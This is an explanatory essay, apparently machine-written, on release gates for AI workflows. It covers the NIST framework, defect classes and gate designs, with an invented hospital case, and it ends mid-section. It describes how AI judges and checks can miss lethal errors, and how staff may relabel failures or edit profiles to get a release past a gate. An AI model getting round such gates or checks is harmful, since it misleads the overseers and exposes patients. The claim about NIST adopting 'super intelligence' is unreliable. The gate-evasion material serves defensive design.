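# Go, revise or stop decisions for AI-assisted workflows that can fail critically

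## The decision and what the NIST framework says about it

An AI-assisted workflow is a sequence of steps in which an AI system does or drafts part of the work and people do, check or approve the rest. For example, a language model might draft replies to insurance claimants, which a claims handler then edits and sends. Before an organisation puts such a workflow into use, someone has to read the test results and choose one of three outcomes: deploy it (go), change something and test again (revise), or not deploy it (stop). The procedure for making this choice is a release gate, which may be a written rule, a committee decision or one manager's judgement.

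The decision is first made after testing and before the first real case. It is made again after every revision, because each one produces new results, and it may need to be revisited once the workflow is in use, because performance can turn out worse than the tests suggested. The evidence usually includes scores on a set of test cases, a list of the worst errors in those cases, a figure for how well the work is done now, and a guess at how many errors the people in the workflow will catch. The quality of this evidence varies widely. A score for ordinary errors may rest on hundreds of observations, while the worst kind of error may have appeared only once or twice, or not at all.

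A critical failure is an error of a type that an organisation has named in advance as severe enough to matter even if it happens once. Naming these types in advance matters because an organisation that waits for the results can nearly always find a reason not to count the errors it saw. A quality threshold is a minimum score on an ordinary measure, such as the share of acceptable outputs, and it tolerates some errors. A hard stop is a rule that a critical failure blocks deployment whatever the other scores are. If an organisation uses both, the same test results can meet the threshold and still trigger the hard stop.

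Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has taken all the steps it planned to reduce it. Risk tolerance is how much risk the organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite the residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Every go decision leaves some residual risk, but it can happen without risk acceptance in this sense. For example, a workflow might launch on its planned date without anyone objecting, and with no record of who judged the remaining errors tolerable.

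### An invented example: the hospital

The following case is invented, and its numbers come from no real hospital. A hospital wants to use a language model to draft discharge medication lists, which set out the drugs and doses a patient takes home. A pharmacist reviews each draft. The hospital has run the model on 300 test cases and has these figures in front of it:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
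| Acceptable drafts in the test | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Quality threshold | 90% |
| Drafts with a potentially lethal error | 2 of 300 (about 0.67%) |
| Cases the hospital handles in a year | 10,000 |
| Potentially lethal errors in the present manual process | 0.2% of cases, or about 20 a year |

The model exceeds its quality threshold by six percentage points. At the rate seen in the test, it would also write about 67 drafts a year with a potentially lethal error, more than three times the 20 a year from the manual process. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 67 are counted before a pharmacist has reviewed the drafts, while the 20 come out of the whole manual process, including any checks. The test rate is also based on only two events, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

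So a manager at this hospital can argue for any of the three decisions from the same numbers. The manager could argue for go because the drafts passed and a pharmacist will read them, for revise because the two lethal errors may share a cause that someone can fix, or for stop because a tool that writes lethal medication lists has no place on a ward.

### From Map and Measure to Manage

An obvious source of guidance for the manager is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Congress directed NIST to develop it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework applies to any sector and any use, so it doesn't address medication lists specifically. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and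 the severity of its consequences. Depending on how an organisation combines the two, a rare lethal error and a frequent trivial one can be rated as equal risks.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, divides the work into four functions: Govern (policies, roles and culture across the organisation), Map (the context and possible harms), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (what to do about the results). Each function has numbered subcategories that describe outcomes for an organisation to achieve. NIST adds that the subcategories are not a checklist and that an organisation may apply only some of them.

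Map provides the information needed for the decision. The hospital's team would write down what the model is for and who will use it (Map 1.1), how much risk the hospital will tolerate (1.5), the limits of the model's knowledge and how people will oversee its output (2.2), what benefits the hospital expects (3.1), and what financial and other harm errors could cause (3.2). Under Map 5.1, the team then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, good or bad, using sources such as past uses in similar settings and public incident reports. By this point, the team should have written down "potentially lethal medication error". NIST expects an organisation that has finished Map to know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system, so the hospital could stop before running any test cases.

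Risk tolerance belongs to Map, which suggests that the hospital sets it before seeing any results. Otherwise, a hospital that had already learned of two lethal errors in 300 drafts could cheat by setting its tolerance at 1%. But NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in any order once a governance structure is in place, so the framework does not require the hospital to set its tolerance first.

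The Measure function supplies the evidence through what NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics starting with the most significant risks and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure. For the hospital, the count of lethal errors therefore comes before the 96%. Measure 1.3 involves assessors from outside the front-line development team. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. This is harder here than it looks, because a pharmacist reads every draft on the ward, but the 300-case test scored the drafts alone.

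Measure 2.6 comes closest to a release rule. To satisfy it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. The hospital could use this to decide on release, but it has to set the risk tolerance itself. If it tolerates no lethal errors in testing, the model fails. If it tolerates them in 1% of drafts, the model's observed rate is within that tolerance. If its standard is "no worse than the manual process", the answer depends on how many errors the pharmacists catch, which nobody has measured.

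NIST does say that managing the risks of AI systems that augment or replace human activity requires baseline metrics for comparison with present practice. It acknowledges that these are hard to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and carry them out differently. The hospital's 0.2% illustrates the problem. A doctor might forget to restart a blood thinner, while a language model might list a drug that the patient has never taken. Each counts as one potentially lethal error, but a pharmacist may be far better at spotting one than the other.

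All of this informs Manage, the function in which the organisation makes the decision. Manage 1.1 covers both whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The hospital's 96% bears mostly on the first question and much less on the second, because a system can work well nearly every time and still be too dangerous to use. NIST's Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework, lists suggested actions for each subcategory. Its advice on Manage 1.1, in NIST's *Manage*, is to use the TEVV results and formally weigh the system's negative risks against its benefits, which NIST describes as standard practice. The advice begins with a reminder that AI may be the wrong solution for a given task, and under Manage 2.1 the organisation also considers viable non-AI alternatives.

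For high-priority risks, Manage 1.3 offers four responses: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. In the hospital they might look like this:

- **Mitigate:** engineers add an automatic check of every draft against the patient's earlier prescriptions, and the hospital tests again. This is a revise decision.
- **Transfer:** the hospital signs a contract under which the vendor pays for any harm. (The Playbook suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts for this purpose.) The bill moves to someone else and the patient is exactly as exposed as before.
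- **Avoid:** the hospital keeps the manual process, either for everyone or only for patients on the most dangerous drugs.
- **Accept:** the hospital goes ahead with the risk as it stands.

The list includes no rule for choosing among the four options, and it does not exclude accepting the risk for any class of harm.

Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents negative residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers", meaning those who obtain the system from someone else. NIST's definitions of residual risk differ slightly. In section 1.2.3 of the framework it is the risk remaining after treatment, in Manage 1.4 it is the sum of all unmitigated risks, and the Playbook applies the term to risks that an organisation chooses to accept or transfer. Suppose the pharmacists catch half of the lethal errors. The half they miss is residual risk under section 1.2.3, but a team that takes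 "unmitigated" literally might leave it out of the file because it counts review as a mitigation. The section 1.2.3 definition is safer to adopt. NIST also acknowledges there that residual risk falls on affected individuals as well as end users, which matters here because a patient is arguably neither an acquirer nor a user of a drafting tool.

Manage 2.4 covers the period after a go decision. The organisation keeps mechanisms in place, with responsibilities assigned and understood, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. For the hospital, this means deciding before launch who may switch the model off and making sure that staff can still write a list by hand when it is off. NIST sets no numerical threshold for when to replace a system or switch it off. If one lethal error reaches a patient in the third month, people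 at the hospital could disagree about whether it is an outcome inconsistent with intended use or the residual risk that the hospital wrote down in advance, and the text would support either reading.

### Unacceptable risk and zero risk

Section 1.2.3, on prioritising risks, contains the two passages that the opposing sides of the dispute are most likely to quote. In the first, NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents and failures will happen anyway and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. In the next paragraph, NIST says that if an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk, work on the system and its use "should cease in a safe manner" until organisations adequately control the risk. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant negative impacts, severe harms that are actually occurring, and catastrophic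 risks.

The passages do not contradict each other. The warning is about any risk above zero, while the instruction is about risk above whatever level is unacceptable, so an organisation that tolerates some risk can follow both. The hospital's risk is above zero, but it is unclear whether it is unacceptable. No patient has come to harm from the model, so no severe harm is "actually occurring". If anything, that phrase describes the manual process, which the instruction does not cover because it is not an AI system. Whether about 67 dangerous drafts a year, with a pharmacist checking them, amount to an imminent significant impact is a matter of judgement, and the section gives no measure for "imminent", "significant" or "catastrophic".

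A supporter of hard stops can point out that the words "such as" make the list of examples open-ended, so a hospital may declare any potentially lethal draft unacceptable and the instruction to cease would then apply. A supporter of weighing can reply that the hospital already tolerates about 20 such errors a year, so a rule of zero for the model alone looks like the unrealistic expectation that NIST warns about. The wording does not favour either reading by much. Treating "cease" as final would be a misuse of the passage, however, because the instruction applies only until the organisation can manage the risk. As a release decision, it is therefore closer to revise than to stop.

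Elsewhere in the framework, NIST asks organisations to deal first with any risk that a system could seriously injure or kill someone, and to give that risk the "most thorough risk management process". It sets no limit on such risks, so a hospital could put its two lethal drafts through a very thorough process and still deploy the system.

### What NIST leaves to the organisation

Three features of the framework keep it from settling the hospital's question. It is voluntary, so the hospital breaks no rule by ignoring Measure 2.6 or the instruction to cease. (Law or sector regulation may bind it separately, and NIST tells organisations to follow whatever applies.)

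NIST also states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. Tolerance depends on the context and use, varies with an organisation's priorities and resources, and is likely to change over time. An organisation should take its risk criteria from existing regulation or from sector or professional guidelines, and where none exist it should "define reasonable risk tolerance". Once it has done so, it can use the framework to manage risk. Where the difficulties of specifying tolerance remain unresolved, NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. The hospital is in much the same position when it has to decide. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and precise threshold values to human judgement.

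NIST also does not name an official who must sign off. Manage 1.1 begins with the words "A determination is made" but does not specify who makes it. Govern 2.3 comes closest, making executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. "Executive leadership" could mean a chief executive, a medical director or a committee that spreads responsibility so widely that no member feels it. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations document their risk acceptance procedures, mark which residual risks they have accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated, and record how they delegate authority. An organisation that followed these suggestions would have most of a sign-off system, but it would have had to design that system itself.

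The NIST framework leans slightly towards weighing risks against benefits, though it can also be quoted in support of treating a single critical flaw as decisive. Section 3 says the decision to deploy should rest on a contextual assessment of trustworthiness and of "the relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits", with input from a broad set of interested parties. But the same section describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with letting a high average make up for a critical flaw.

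### Where the framework stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it, according to the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST plans to update the Playbook once the revision is complete. By early December 2026 it had published no revised version. NIST originally planned a formal review with outside input no later than 2028. But in July 2025 the White House AI Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records. If NIST carries out that directive narrowly, the deletions would affect the Govern entries on workforce diversity but not the passages on risk tolerance and deployment. Whether the revision will go further is not yet known.

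Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, which may confuse people looking for these documents. The framework has so far kept its name.

A 2024 profile applied version 1.0 to generative AI, and two newer documents also build on that version. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a short concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which will give guidance on applying the framework in that field. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists stringent requirements that the profile will address, including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and emphasises rigorous testing. Its examples include systems that alert human supervisors when conditions turn bad. If the finished profile made fail-safe operation a condition of deployment, it would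 come closer to a hard stop than anything in version 1.0. The note is a plan for writing guidance and sets no threshold.

The other document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), deals with evidence. It announced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment that fits an organisation's own objectives. The organisation then tests the system through a set of "events" and "tools", which yield data on the concepts it wants to measure. This method could give the hospital a better test than scoring 300 drafts without a pharmacist. NIST presents it as a way to produce meaningful information about how a system performs, but the announcement mentions no pass mark, so the hospital would still have to decide what result is good enough.

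### Three views of the decision

People who have to make that choice tend to take one of three positions. Some hold that a critical failure should block release, so the hospital should not deploy until someone has fixed the cause of the two lethal drafts and tested again. Others hold that the hospital should weigh the model's failures against its benefits and the errors of the manual process, and deploy if patients would be better off overall. Still others hold that a named official with the authority to decide should review the evidence and either accept the remaining risk in writing or refuse it.

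## The view that one critical failure should block deployment

Supporters of a hard stop would not let the hospital go live with a model that wrote two potentially lethal medication lists in 300, however good the other 298 were. They argue that an average can hide dangerous errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen primary-care clinics in Kenya. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters contained an actively harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medication. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patient injured by the advice, but a manager who saw only the 99% figure would not have known how often the model's recommendations were harmful.

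Many managers will see only an aggregate measure such as accuracy. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review of AI in medication safety, which found that researchers mostly report measures of this kind and rarely report the clinical consequences of failures.

Someone who prefers to weigh risks against benefits can accept all this and simply ask for the lethal errors on a separate line. The hard stop needs a further premise, which is that good work elsewhere cannot make up for some errors. Many errors do trade off. A clumsy draft costs a pharmacist a few minutes, and a good one saves a few. But a patient who takes ten times the intended dose gains nothing from 288 accurate lists written for other people. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, puts this premise into a formula for releasing the output of AI agents. Slightly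 simplified, it is:

$$\text{accept} \iff g_1 = g_2 = \dots = g_n = 1 \ \text{ and } \ q \ge \theta$$

Each *g* is a mandatory check, equal to 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, *q* is a quality score, and *θ* is the quality threshold. Liu calls these gates non-compensatory because a release cannot pass if any *g* is 0, however high *q* is. In one incident behind the proposal, an automated research pipeline gave 100 points to a package with no completed dossiers and four known gaps. Liu has not yet tested whether the full scheme works better than existing checks.

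A formula that only penalises weak scores does not ensure that one critical failure blocks deployment. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) scores an AI agent from 0 to 100 on each of four areas: behaviour, operating context, compliance evidence and governance. He combines the scores with a geometric mean, which drops further than an ordinary average when one score is low. But three scores of 95 and one of 50 still have a geometric mean of about 81, only slightly below their ordinary average of about 84. Bousetouane therefore caps the final score just below the minimum for release when there is a hard block condition, such as a critical safety failure.

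A release threshold set before the test is also harder to argue away afterwards. For this reason, Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, want teams to set their thresholds before the scores arrive, though they admit they did not do so in their own worked example. This argument supports committing in advance more than it supports zero tolerance, since a hospital could equally commit in advance to "no more than 0.2%". Zero tolerance has the advantage of simplicity, because one confirmed lethal draft breaks the rule and nobody has to estimate a rate.

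### Critical, major and minor defects

The idea of treating some errors as a separate class predates AI-assisted workflows. Quality Magazine traces the inspection tables behind it to 1942 and 1943, when the US Army needed to judge munitions without testing every one, because testing destroys them. The tables became the military standard MIL-STD-105, first issued in 1950. Its last edition, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), sorts defects into three classes by their consequences.

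| Class | Meaning in the 1989 standard | Example in a medication list |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or is likely to stop a major item such as an aircraft from performing its function | A weekly drug listed as a daily one, at a lethal dose |
| Major | Likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability | No end date for a course of antibiotics |
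| Minor | Unlikely to reduce usability materially | A brand name where the hospital uses generic names |

The standard was meant to let buyers accept batches with a small rate of defects, which they could set separately for each class of defect. Zero tolerance came from the specifications for particular products, not from the standard itself. Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military specification, inspectors check every item in a batch for critical characteristics and reject the whole batch if one item fails. They check only a sample for the other characteristics.

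The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105 in 1995, but US procurement rules still use the three classes. Under the current text, *FAR Overhaul*, a contracting officer ordinarily must reject supplies with a critical or major nonconformance. The officer may still accept them for reasons such as economy or urgency, after considering technical advice that the item is safe to use. Industrial practice therefore offers precedents for both a strict block and a block that allows exceptions.

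Unlike a factory inspector, who can check every item in a batch and throw the bad ones away, the hospital has tested 300 drafts that are not among the 10,000 lists it will issue next year. The two lethal errors in the test are evidence about the process that will write those lists. Because there is no bad batch to throw away, the hospital has to hold back the process itself.

### How the AGO gate reaches a decision

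In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a release gate that an IT consulting firm uses on its clients' systems. They built the gate for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. A tool that drafts medication lists from patient records could work this way.

AGO runs several checks on every test case, in three layers:

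- **Fixed rules** test whether the system retrieved the documents it needed, in the right version, and whether the answer contains expected terms or forbidden phrases.
- **Guardrails** look for leaked personal data, leaked passwords, malformed output and prompt injection (text planted in the input to hijack the model).
- **An AI judge**, a language model that scores another system's outputs, rates whether the retrieved documents are relevant, whether the answer sticks to them and whether it addresses the question.

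The team gives each check a mode. A failed check in *observe* mode appears in the report but changes nothing, one in *review* mode sends the case to a person, and one in *block* mode blocks it. The modes and thresholds are stored in a settings file called a profile, and AGO keeps a record of every version.

For a test case *x*, let *M(x)* be the set of check results and *F(x)* the checks that failed. Let *C* be a fixed set of critical checks. The decision on a single case is then:

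$$
\text{dec}(x)=\begin{cases}
\text{not evaluable} & \text{if } M(x) \text{ is empty}\\
\text{block} & \text{if any check in } F(x) \text{ is in block mode or in } C\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if any other check in } F(x) \text{ is in review mode}\\
\text{promote} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

AGO applies the lines in order and stops at the first that fits. It then combines the cases into a decision on the whole test run, *D*:

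$$
\text{dec}(D)=\begin{cases}
\text{block} & \text{if any case is block}\\
\text{not evaluable} & \text{if every case is not evaluable}\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if any case is manual review or not evaluable}\\
\text{promote} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Neither rule uses a pass rate, so one blocked case among 300 has the same effect as 200. A separate statistical gate compares the new version's pass rate with the old version's, but it cannot override a block.

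The set *C* contains missing required documents, a wrong source or version, forbidden phrases, detected personal data, secrets or prompt injection, and violations of the output format. Any of these blocks deployment, regardless of the mode set in the profile. If a consultant sets the personal-data check to "observe", by mistake or to get a release through, a leak still blocks deployment. Zeloni and colleagues treat this precedence as part of what a decision means and leave risk appetite to the profile's thresholds.

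They also adopt a principle they call "no implicit pass", under which missing evidence can lead to manual review or to "not evaluable" but never to promotion. Suppose the AI judge is meant to return a score between 0 and 1 but returns 7, or a sentence. If software silently changed the 7 to a 1, the malfunction would be recorded as a confident pass. AGO instead marks the check as failed and sends the case to a person. Guardrails must also report a result every time they run, so that a timeout is recorded.

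Other designers have reached much the same principle. In Bousetouane's index, missing evidence on a required dimension keeps the score below the level needed for release until someone supplies it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a way to vet AI judges for medical use, called MedJUDGE. In its higher-risk tiers, any untested critical safety dimension blocks deployment.

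However, the principle covers only checks that someone has set up and that then return nothing usable. If nobody at the hospital sets up a check for lethal doses, *F(x)* will never contain one, and a lethal draft that passes every other check still gets a "promote" decision. A hard stop works only if someone has identified the failure and found a way to detect it.

AGO's block may also not be final. Consultants review every case and run that the gate does not promote, and Zeloni and colleagues describe the gate as an escalation mechanism that leaves the decision to people. They give no rule on whether a consultant may release a blocked version. The gate is still a hard stop, but an organisation that adopted it would have to decide who, if anyone, can lift a block.

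### The hospital's drafts under AGO's rules

Lethal medication errors are not in *C*, which Zeloni and colleagues wrote for business documents. The hospital would have to add its own check, "no potentially lethal error", and set it to block. Suppose pharmacists read all 300 drafts and supply the result, and the hospital puts ordinary quality in review mode. The cases then come out like this:

| Drafts | Failed check | Decision on each |
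|---|---|---|
| 288 | None | Promote |
| 10 | Ordinary quality | Manual review |
| 2 | Potentially lethal error | Block |

The run averages 96%, well above the hospital's 90% threshold, but the decision is still to block deployment. The decision would be the same if 299 drafts were perfect and one was lethal.

Even without the two lethal drafts, the ten ordinary failures would send the run to manual review, because AGO promotes a run only if every case qualifies for promotion. A hospital that wants to tolerate a 10% rate of ordinary errors would have to put the quality check in observe mode and apply its 90% threshold separately. This setup has the same form as Liu's formula, with one mandatory check and a separate quality score.

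Having pharmacists read every draft is expensive, and the hospital would have to pay for it again after each revision, so it may want an AI judge to look for the lethal errors. AGO lets a judge's score block a release only after the team has validated that judge for the relevant field. A validation good enough to support decisions requires at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently, with each class making up at least 30% of them. The hospital has only two lethal drafts and would need about 30.

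It could make the rest by planting errors in good drafts, which is roughly how Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six AI judges. Ghafouri inserted eight kinds of error into verified records of AI agents working with patient files, producing 416 faulty records. Only MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine that a hospital might well have picked, missed potentially dangerous overdoses. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that could see the full patient record detected 97% of the planted errors. That is good for a screening tool, but a gate that relied on it would still pass some dangerous drafts. The benchmark's original grading software did far worse on one type of error, accepting all 38 records in which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check.

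### Two gates with thresholds instead of hard stops

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate whose outcomes sound similar but follow a different logic. It tests a marketing assistant built from several AI agents each time developers merge a change. It measures five things: task success (target 80%), keeping track of context over a long exchange (90%), safety (95%), citing evidence (80%) and response time (under 15 seconds for 95% of requests). If every measure meets its target, the decision is *promote*. If any percentage score falls below 70% of its target, the decision is *rollback*, which rejects the build. Anything in between is *hold*, and engineers investigate.

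The critical line for safety is therefore 66.5%, or 70% of 95%. An assistant that failed a third of its safety tests would get a hold, and one that failed a twentieth could be promoted. Over 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 and rolled back two, both because only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Of the 36 promoted runs, 34 had failed some safety tests. That may be tolerable for a marketing assistant, but it means the gate has no hard stop, because the critical line depends on how far the average has fallen and not on the kind of error.

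For health care, Maiorano suggests raising the safety target to at least 99%. If the hospital counted each draft as one safety test, its model would pass 298 of 300, or 99.3%. That meets the stricter target, so the gate would promote the model if its other scores were also high enough.

MERCI Cards come closer to a hard stop. Komarla and Szymanski developed them with Redo.io, a nonprofit that produces statistical reports for challenges to criminal sentences under California's Racial Justice Act. A language model writes the narrative part of each report, and an attorney reviews it before filing. The team scores the reports from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of quality, using an AI judge, human reviewers or both. Writing *J* for the judge's scores, *H* for the reviewers' scores, a bar for an average over all dimensions and *δ* for a minimum that the team chooses, the release rule is:

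$$
\text{release} \iff \bar J \ge \delta_J,\ \ \bar H \ge \delta_H,\ \text{ and } J_d \ge \delta_{J,d},\ H_d \ge \delta_{H,d}\ \text{ for every dimension } d
$$

A floor is a minimum score for a single dimension, which prevents a high score on one dimension from offsetting a low score on another. In the published example, the judge's overall average was 0.92, but the reports scored only 0.74 on comparing statistical methods and 0.75 on stating the limits of the data. Both scores would have failed a uniform floor of 0.80. The team recorded the decision as "iterate" and did not release.

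However, each dimension's score is an average over all the reports. If the hospital made "no lethal error" a dimension, its model would score 0.993 and pass even a floor of 0.99. Only a floor of exactly 1 would ensure that a single lethal error blocks deployment, but the framework doesn't require that and allows the team to set a floor as low as 0.

| Design | What prevents release | Two lethal drafts in 300 |
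|---|---|---|
| AGO (Zeloni and colleagues) | One failed critical or blocking check in one case | Block, if the hospital has set up the check |
| ProofAgent Index (Bousetouane) | One hard block condition | Blocked, if they count as a critical safety failure |
| Self-testing gate (Maiorano) | Any measure that misses its target | Promote, at a 99% safety target |
| MERCI Cards (Komarla and Szymanski) | An overall score below its threshold, or any dimension's average below its floor | Release, unless that dimension's floor is above 0.993 |

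AGO and the ProofAgent Index contain hard stops. The self-testing gate has only thresholds, and MERCI Cards have thresholds that a team could tighten into a hard stop.

### What "revise" requires

A block, like NIST's instruction to cease, lasts until someone has dealt with the cause. The hospital still has to decide whether to revise the workflow or stop. Revising takes four steps, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to skip the first and the last.

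The hospital should diagnose the failure. If both lethal drafts listed methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take once a week, as a daily drug, the errors probably share a cause. For example, doctors may record the weekly schedule in a free-text note that the model overlooks. If one draft had the methotrexate error and the other listed another patient's insulin, the hospital would have two causes to find and more reason to suspect others. When a batch fails under *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, the manufacturer must likewise find the cause and change the process, as well as sort out the bad units, before resubmitting the batch.

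The hospital could change the system by adding a rule that flags any daily dose of methotrexate, or narrow its use by not using the model for patients on drugs with unusual schedules. Narrowing the use is often quicker and easier to verify, but it gives up some of the benefit.

Failed cases are worth adding to the test set. In Maiorano's framework, every failure that leads to a hold or rollback becomes a new test scenario so that it cannot return unnoticed. Partly for this reason, the test set grew from 59 scenarios to 133 in four weeks.

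If the hospital reruns the same 300 cases and the two errors are gone, it learns only that the fix works on two drafts the engineers were looking at when they wrote it. It needs to retest on cases the engineers have not seen, including plenty of patients on methotrexate and similar drugs. Maiorano argues that the marketing team had not overfitted, meaning tuned the assistant and the tests to each other, because task success fell slightly as the test set grew. This is weak evidence, since harder new questions would lower the average even if the team had overfitted to the old ones. Maiorano acknowledges that separating the effect of overfitting from that of harder questions would take experiments on a fixed test set.

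The Redo.io example shows that a change meant to fix a weakness may not fix it. Comparison of statistical methods had been the weakest dimension in the previous round, so the team expanded the background material on it and gave it five times the weight of any other dimension when choosing a model. The judge's score rose by 0.05 and the human reviewers' score fell by 0.02, though the reviewers agreed so little that the team did not rely on their scores. Komarla and Szymanski also point out that changing the scoring criteria changes what the scores measure, so a team can compare rounds only on the dimensions it left unchanged.

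Someone also has to decide when to stop revising. In defence manufacturing, the customer may have a say. Under the supplier quality terms of L-3 Fuzing & Ordnance Systems (2024), a supplier can restart only after the company has approved the restart and the supplier has met any conditions attached. The 1989 standard limits repeated failure. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches under the standard until the manufacturer has taken corrective action. Komarla and Szymanski set no limit, but they treat stopping without release as a legitimate result that should be recorded. The final card lists the configuration the team reached, the dimensions that failed and why the team thinks the gap did not close. If a better model appears a year later, the hospital can reconsider release without repeating this work.

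### Relabelled failures

An obvious way to avoid a hard stop is to classify the critical failure as less serious. This is tempting when whoever classifies a defect also determines how many people have to agree to accept it, as in procurement. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the office administering a contract can usually accept a minor nonconformance alone. A critical one has to go to the contracting officer, who needs the agreement of the technical specialists and, where health is involved, the responsible health official. At the hospital, a project lead might say that any pharmacist would have noticed a daily dose of methotrexate, so the error was "major" at worst.

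The best defence is to define critical failures by their consequences. For the hospital, this means asking what would happen if the patient took the drugs exactly as the draft listed them. Whether a pharmacist would catch the error is a separate question with its own evidence, and including it in the definition would make nearly every error minor. It also helps if the person who classifies the errors has no stake in the launch and works from written examples.

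No profile setting can downgrade the failures in AGO's fixed set *C*. The hospital's own lethal-error check would have less protection because it sits in the profile, where a later edit could change it from block to review. AGO saves a copy of the profile with every run, so there would be a record of the edit, but someone would have to check the copies to notice it.

Relabelling can also happen without intent to cheat. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists confusion between minor and life-threatening errors as a critical risk of AI judges, and rates it as very harmful and hard to detect. It proposes testing the judge on known errors across the whole range of severity.

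The objection is fair, but it also applies to weighing failures, which requires judging how bad each one is. Under a hard stop, a single label can reverse the decision, so people are more tempted to change it, but the change is easier to spot than a small adjustment to one of many weights.

### Blocks that people learn to ignore

The other common objection is that a gate with too many blocking checks will raise so many false alarms that people will find ways around it. If one failed case blocks the run and a check wrongly fires on 1% of good drafts, a test of 300 good drafts has about a 95% chance of at least one false block. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% lowers the chance to about 26%, but using ten independent checks with that rate raises it back to about 95%. A hospital with such a gate would see a block after almost every test, and its staff would soon assume that the next one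 was false.

Blocking checks vary widely in quality. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks that stop an AI agent from taking actions against policy. With four checks in place, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. But when the researchers audited a set of five, removing a check lowered the success rate in only one case, the check on whether a cancellation was eligible. Every action that check had blocked deserved blocking. Another check had such poor precision that the researchers recommended revising it before wider use. These checks act on single actions while the agent is working, so they are not release gates, but a release gate built from unaudited checks would have the same problem.

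The objection therefore supports having only a few hard stops and testing them well, but it is a weak argument against having any. Zeloni and colleagues reserve profile-level blocking for critical violations such as leaks of personal data, and they start AI judges in review mode and give them more authority only after validation. The hospital probably needs only one blocking check, for lethal errors, with a pharmacist confirming each alarm. When an alarm turns out to be false, the hospital should correct the check and run the test again, because staff who override one alarm will find it easier to override the next.

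## The view that failures should be weighed against benefits and alternatives

Someone who weighs failures against benefits would start with the 20 potentially lethal errors that the hospital's manual process already produces each year. If the new workflow would produce fewer, refusing to deploy it leaves more patients in danger.

The argument assumes that every way of doing the work can fail critically, which is true of most dangerous work. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of electricity in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life support machines. Banning every technology that sometimes kills would therefore mean more deaths.

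At this hospital, supporters of weighing compare the model's lethal errors with those of the manual process. A patient endangered by the manual process has as strong a claim to protection as one endangered by the model. Supporters of weighing can therefore agree with supporters of a hard stop that 288 good drafts can't make up for a lethal one. Time and money also count, though for less. If each draft saved a doctor ten minutes, the hospital would gain about 1,670 hours a year for other patients.

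### Expected harm at the hospital

Let *N* be the number of cases a year, *p* the share of drafts with a potentially lethal error, and *c* the share of those errors that pharmacists catch. If pharmacists catch nine in ten, the expected number that reach patients each year is:

$$N \times p \times (1-c) = 10{,}000 \times \tfrac{2}{300} \times (1-0.9) \approx 6.7$$

So about 7 of the model's 67 dangerous drafts a year would get past the pharmacists, compared with 20 errors under the manual process. On these figures, someone weighing the harms would deploy the model, while someone applying a hard stop would block it. The result depends heavily on the pharmacists:

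| Share of lethal errors caught | Errors reaching patients each year | Compared with the manual process |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 13 more |
| 70% | 20 | The same |
| 90% | 7 | 13 fewer |
| 95% | 3 | 17 fewer |

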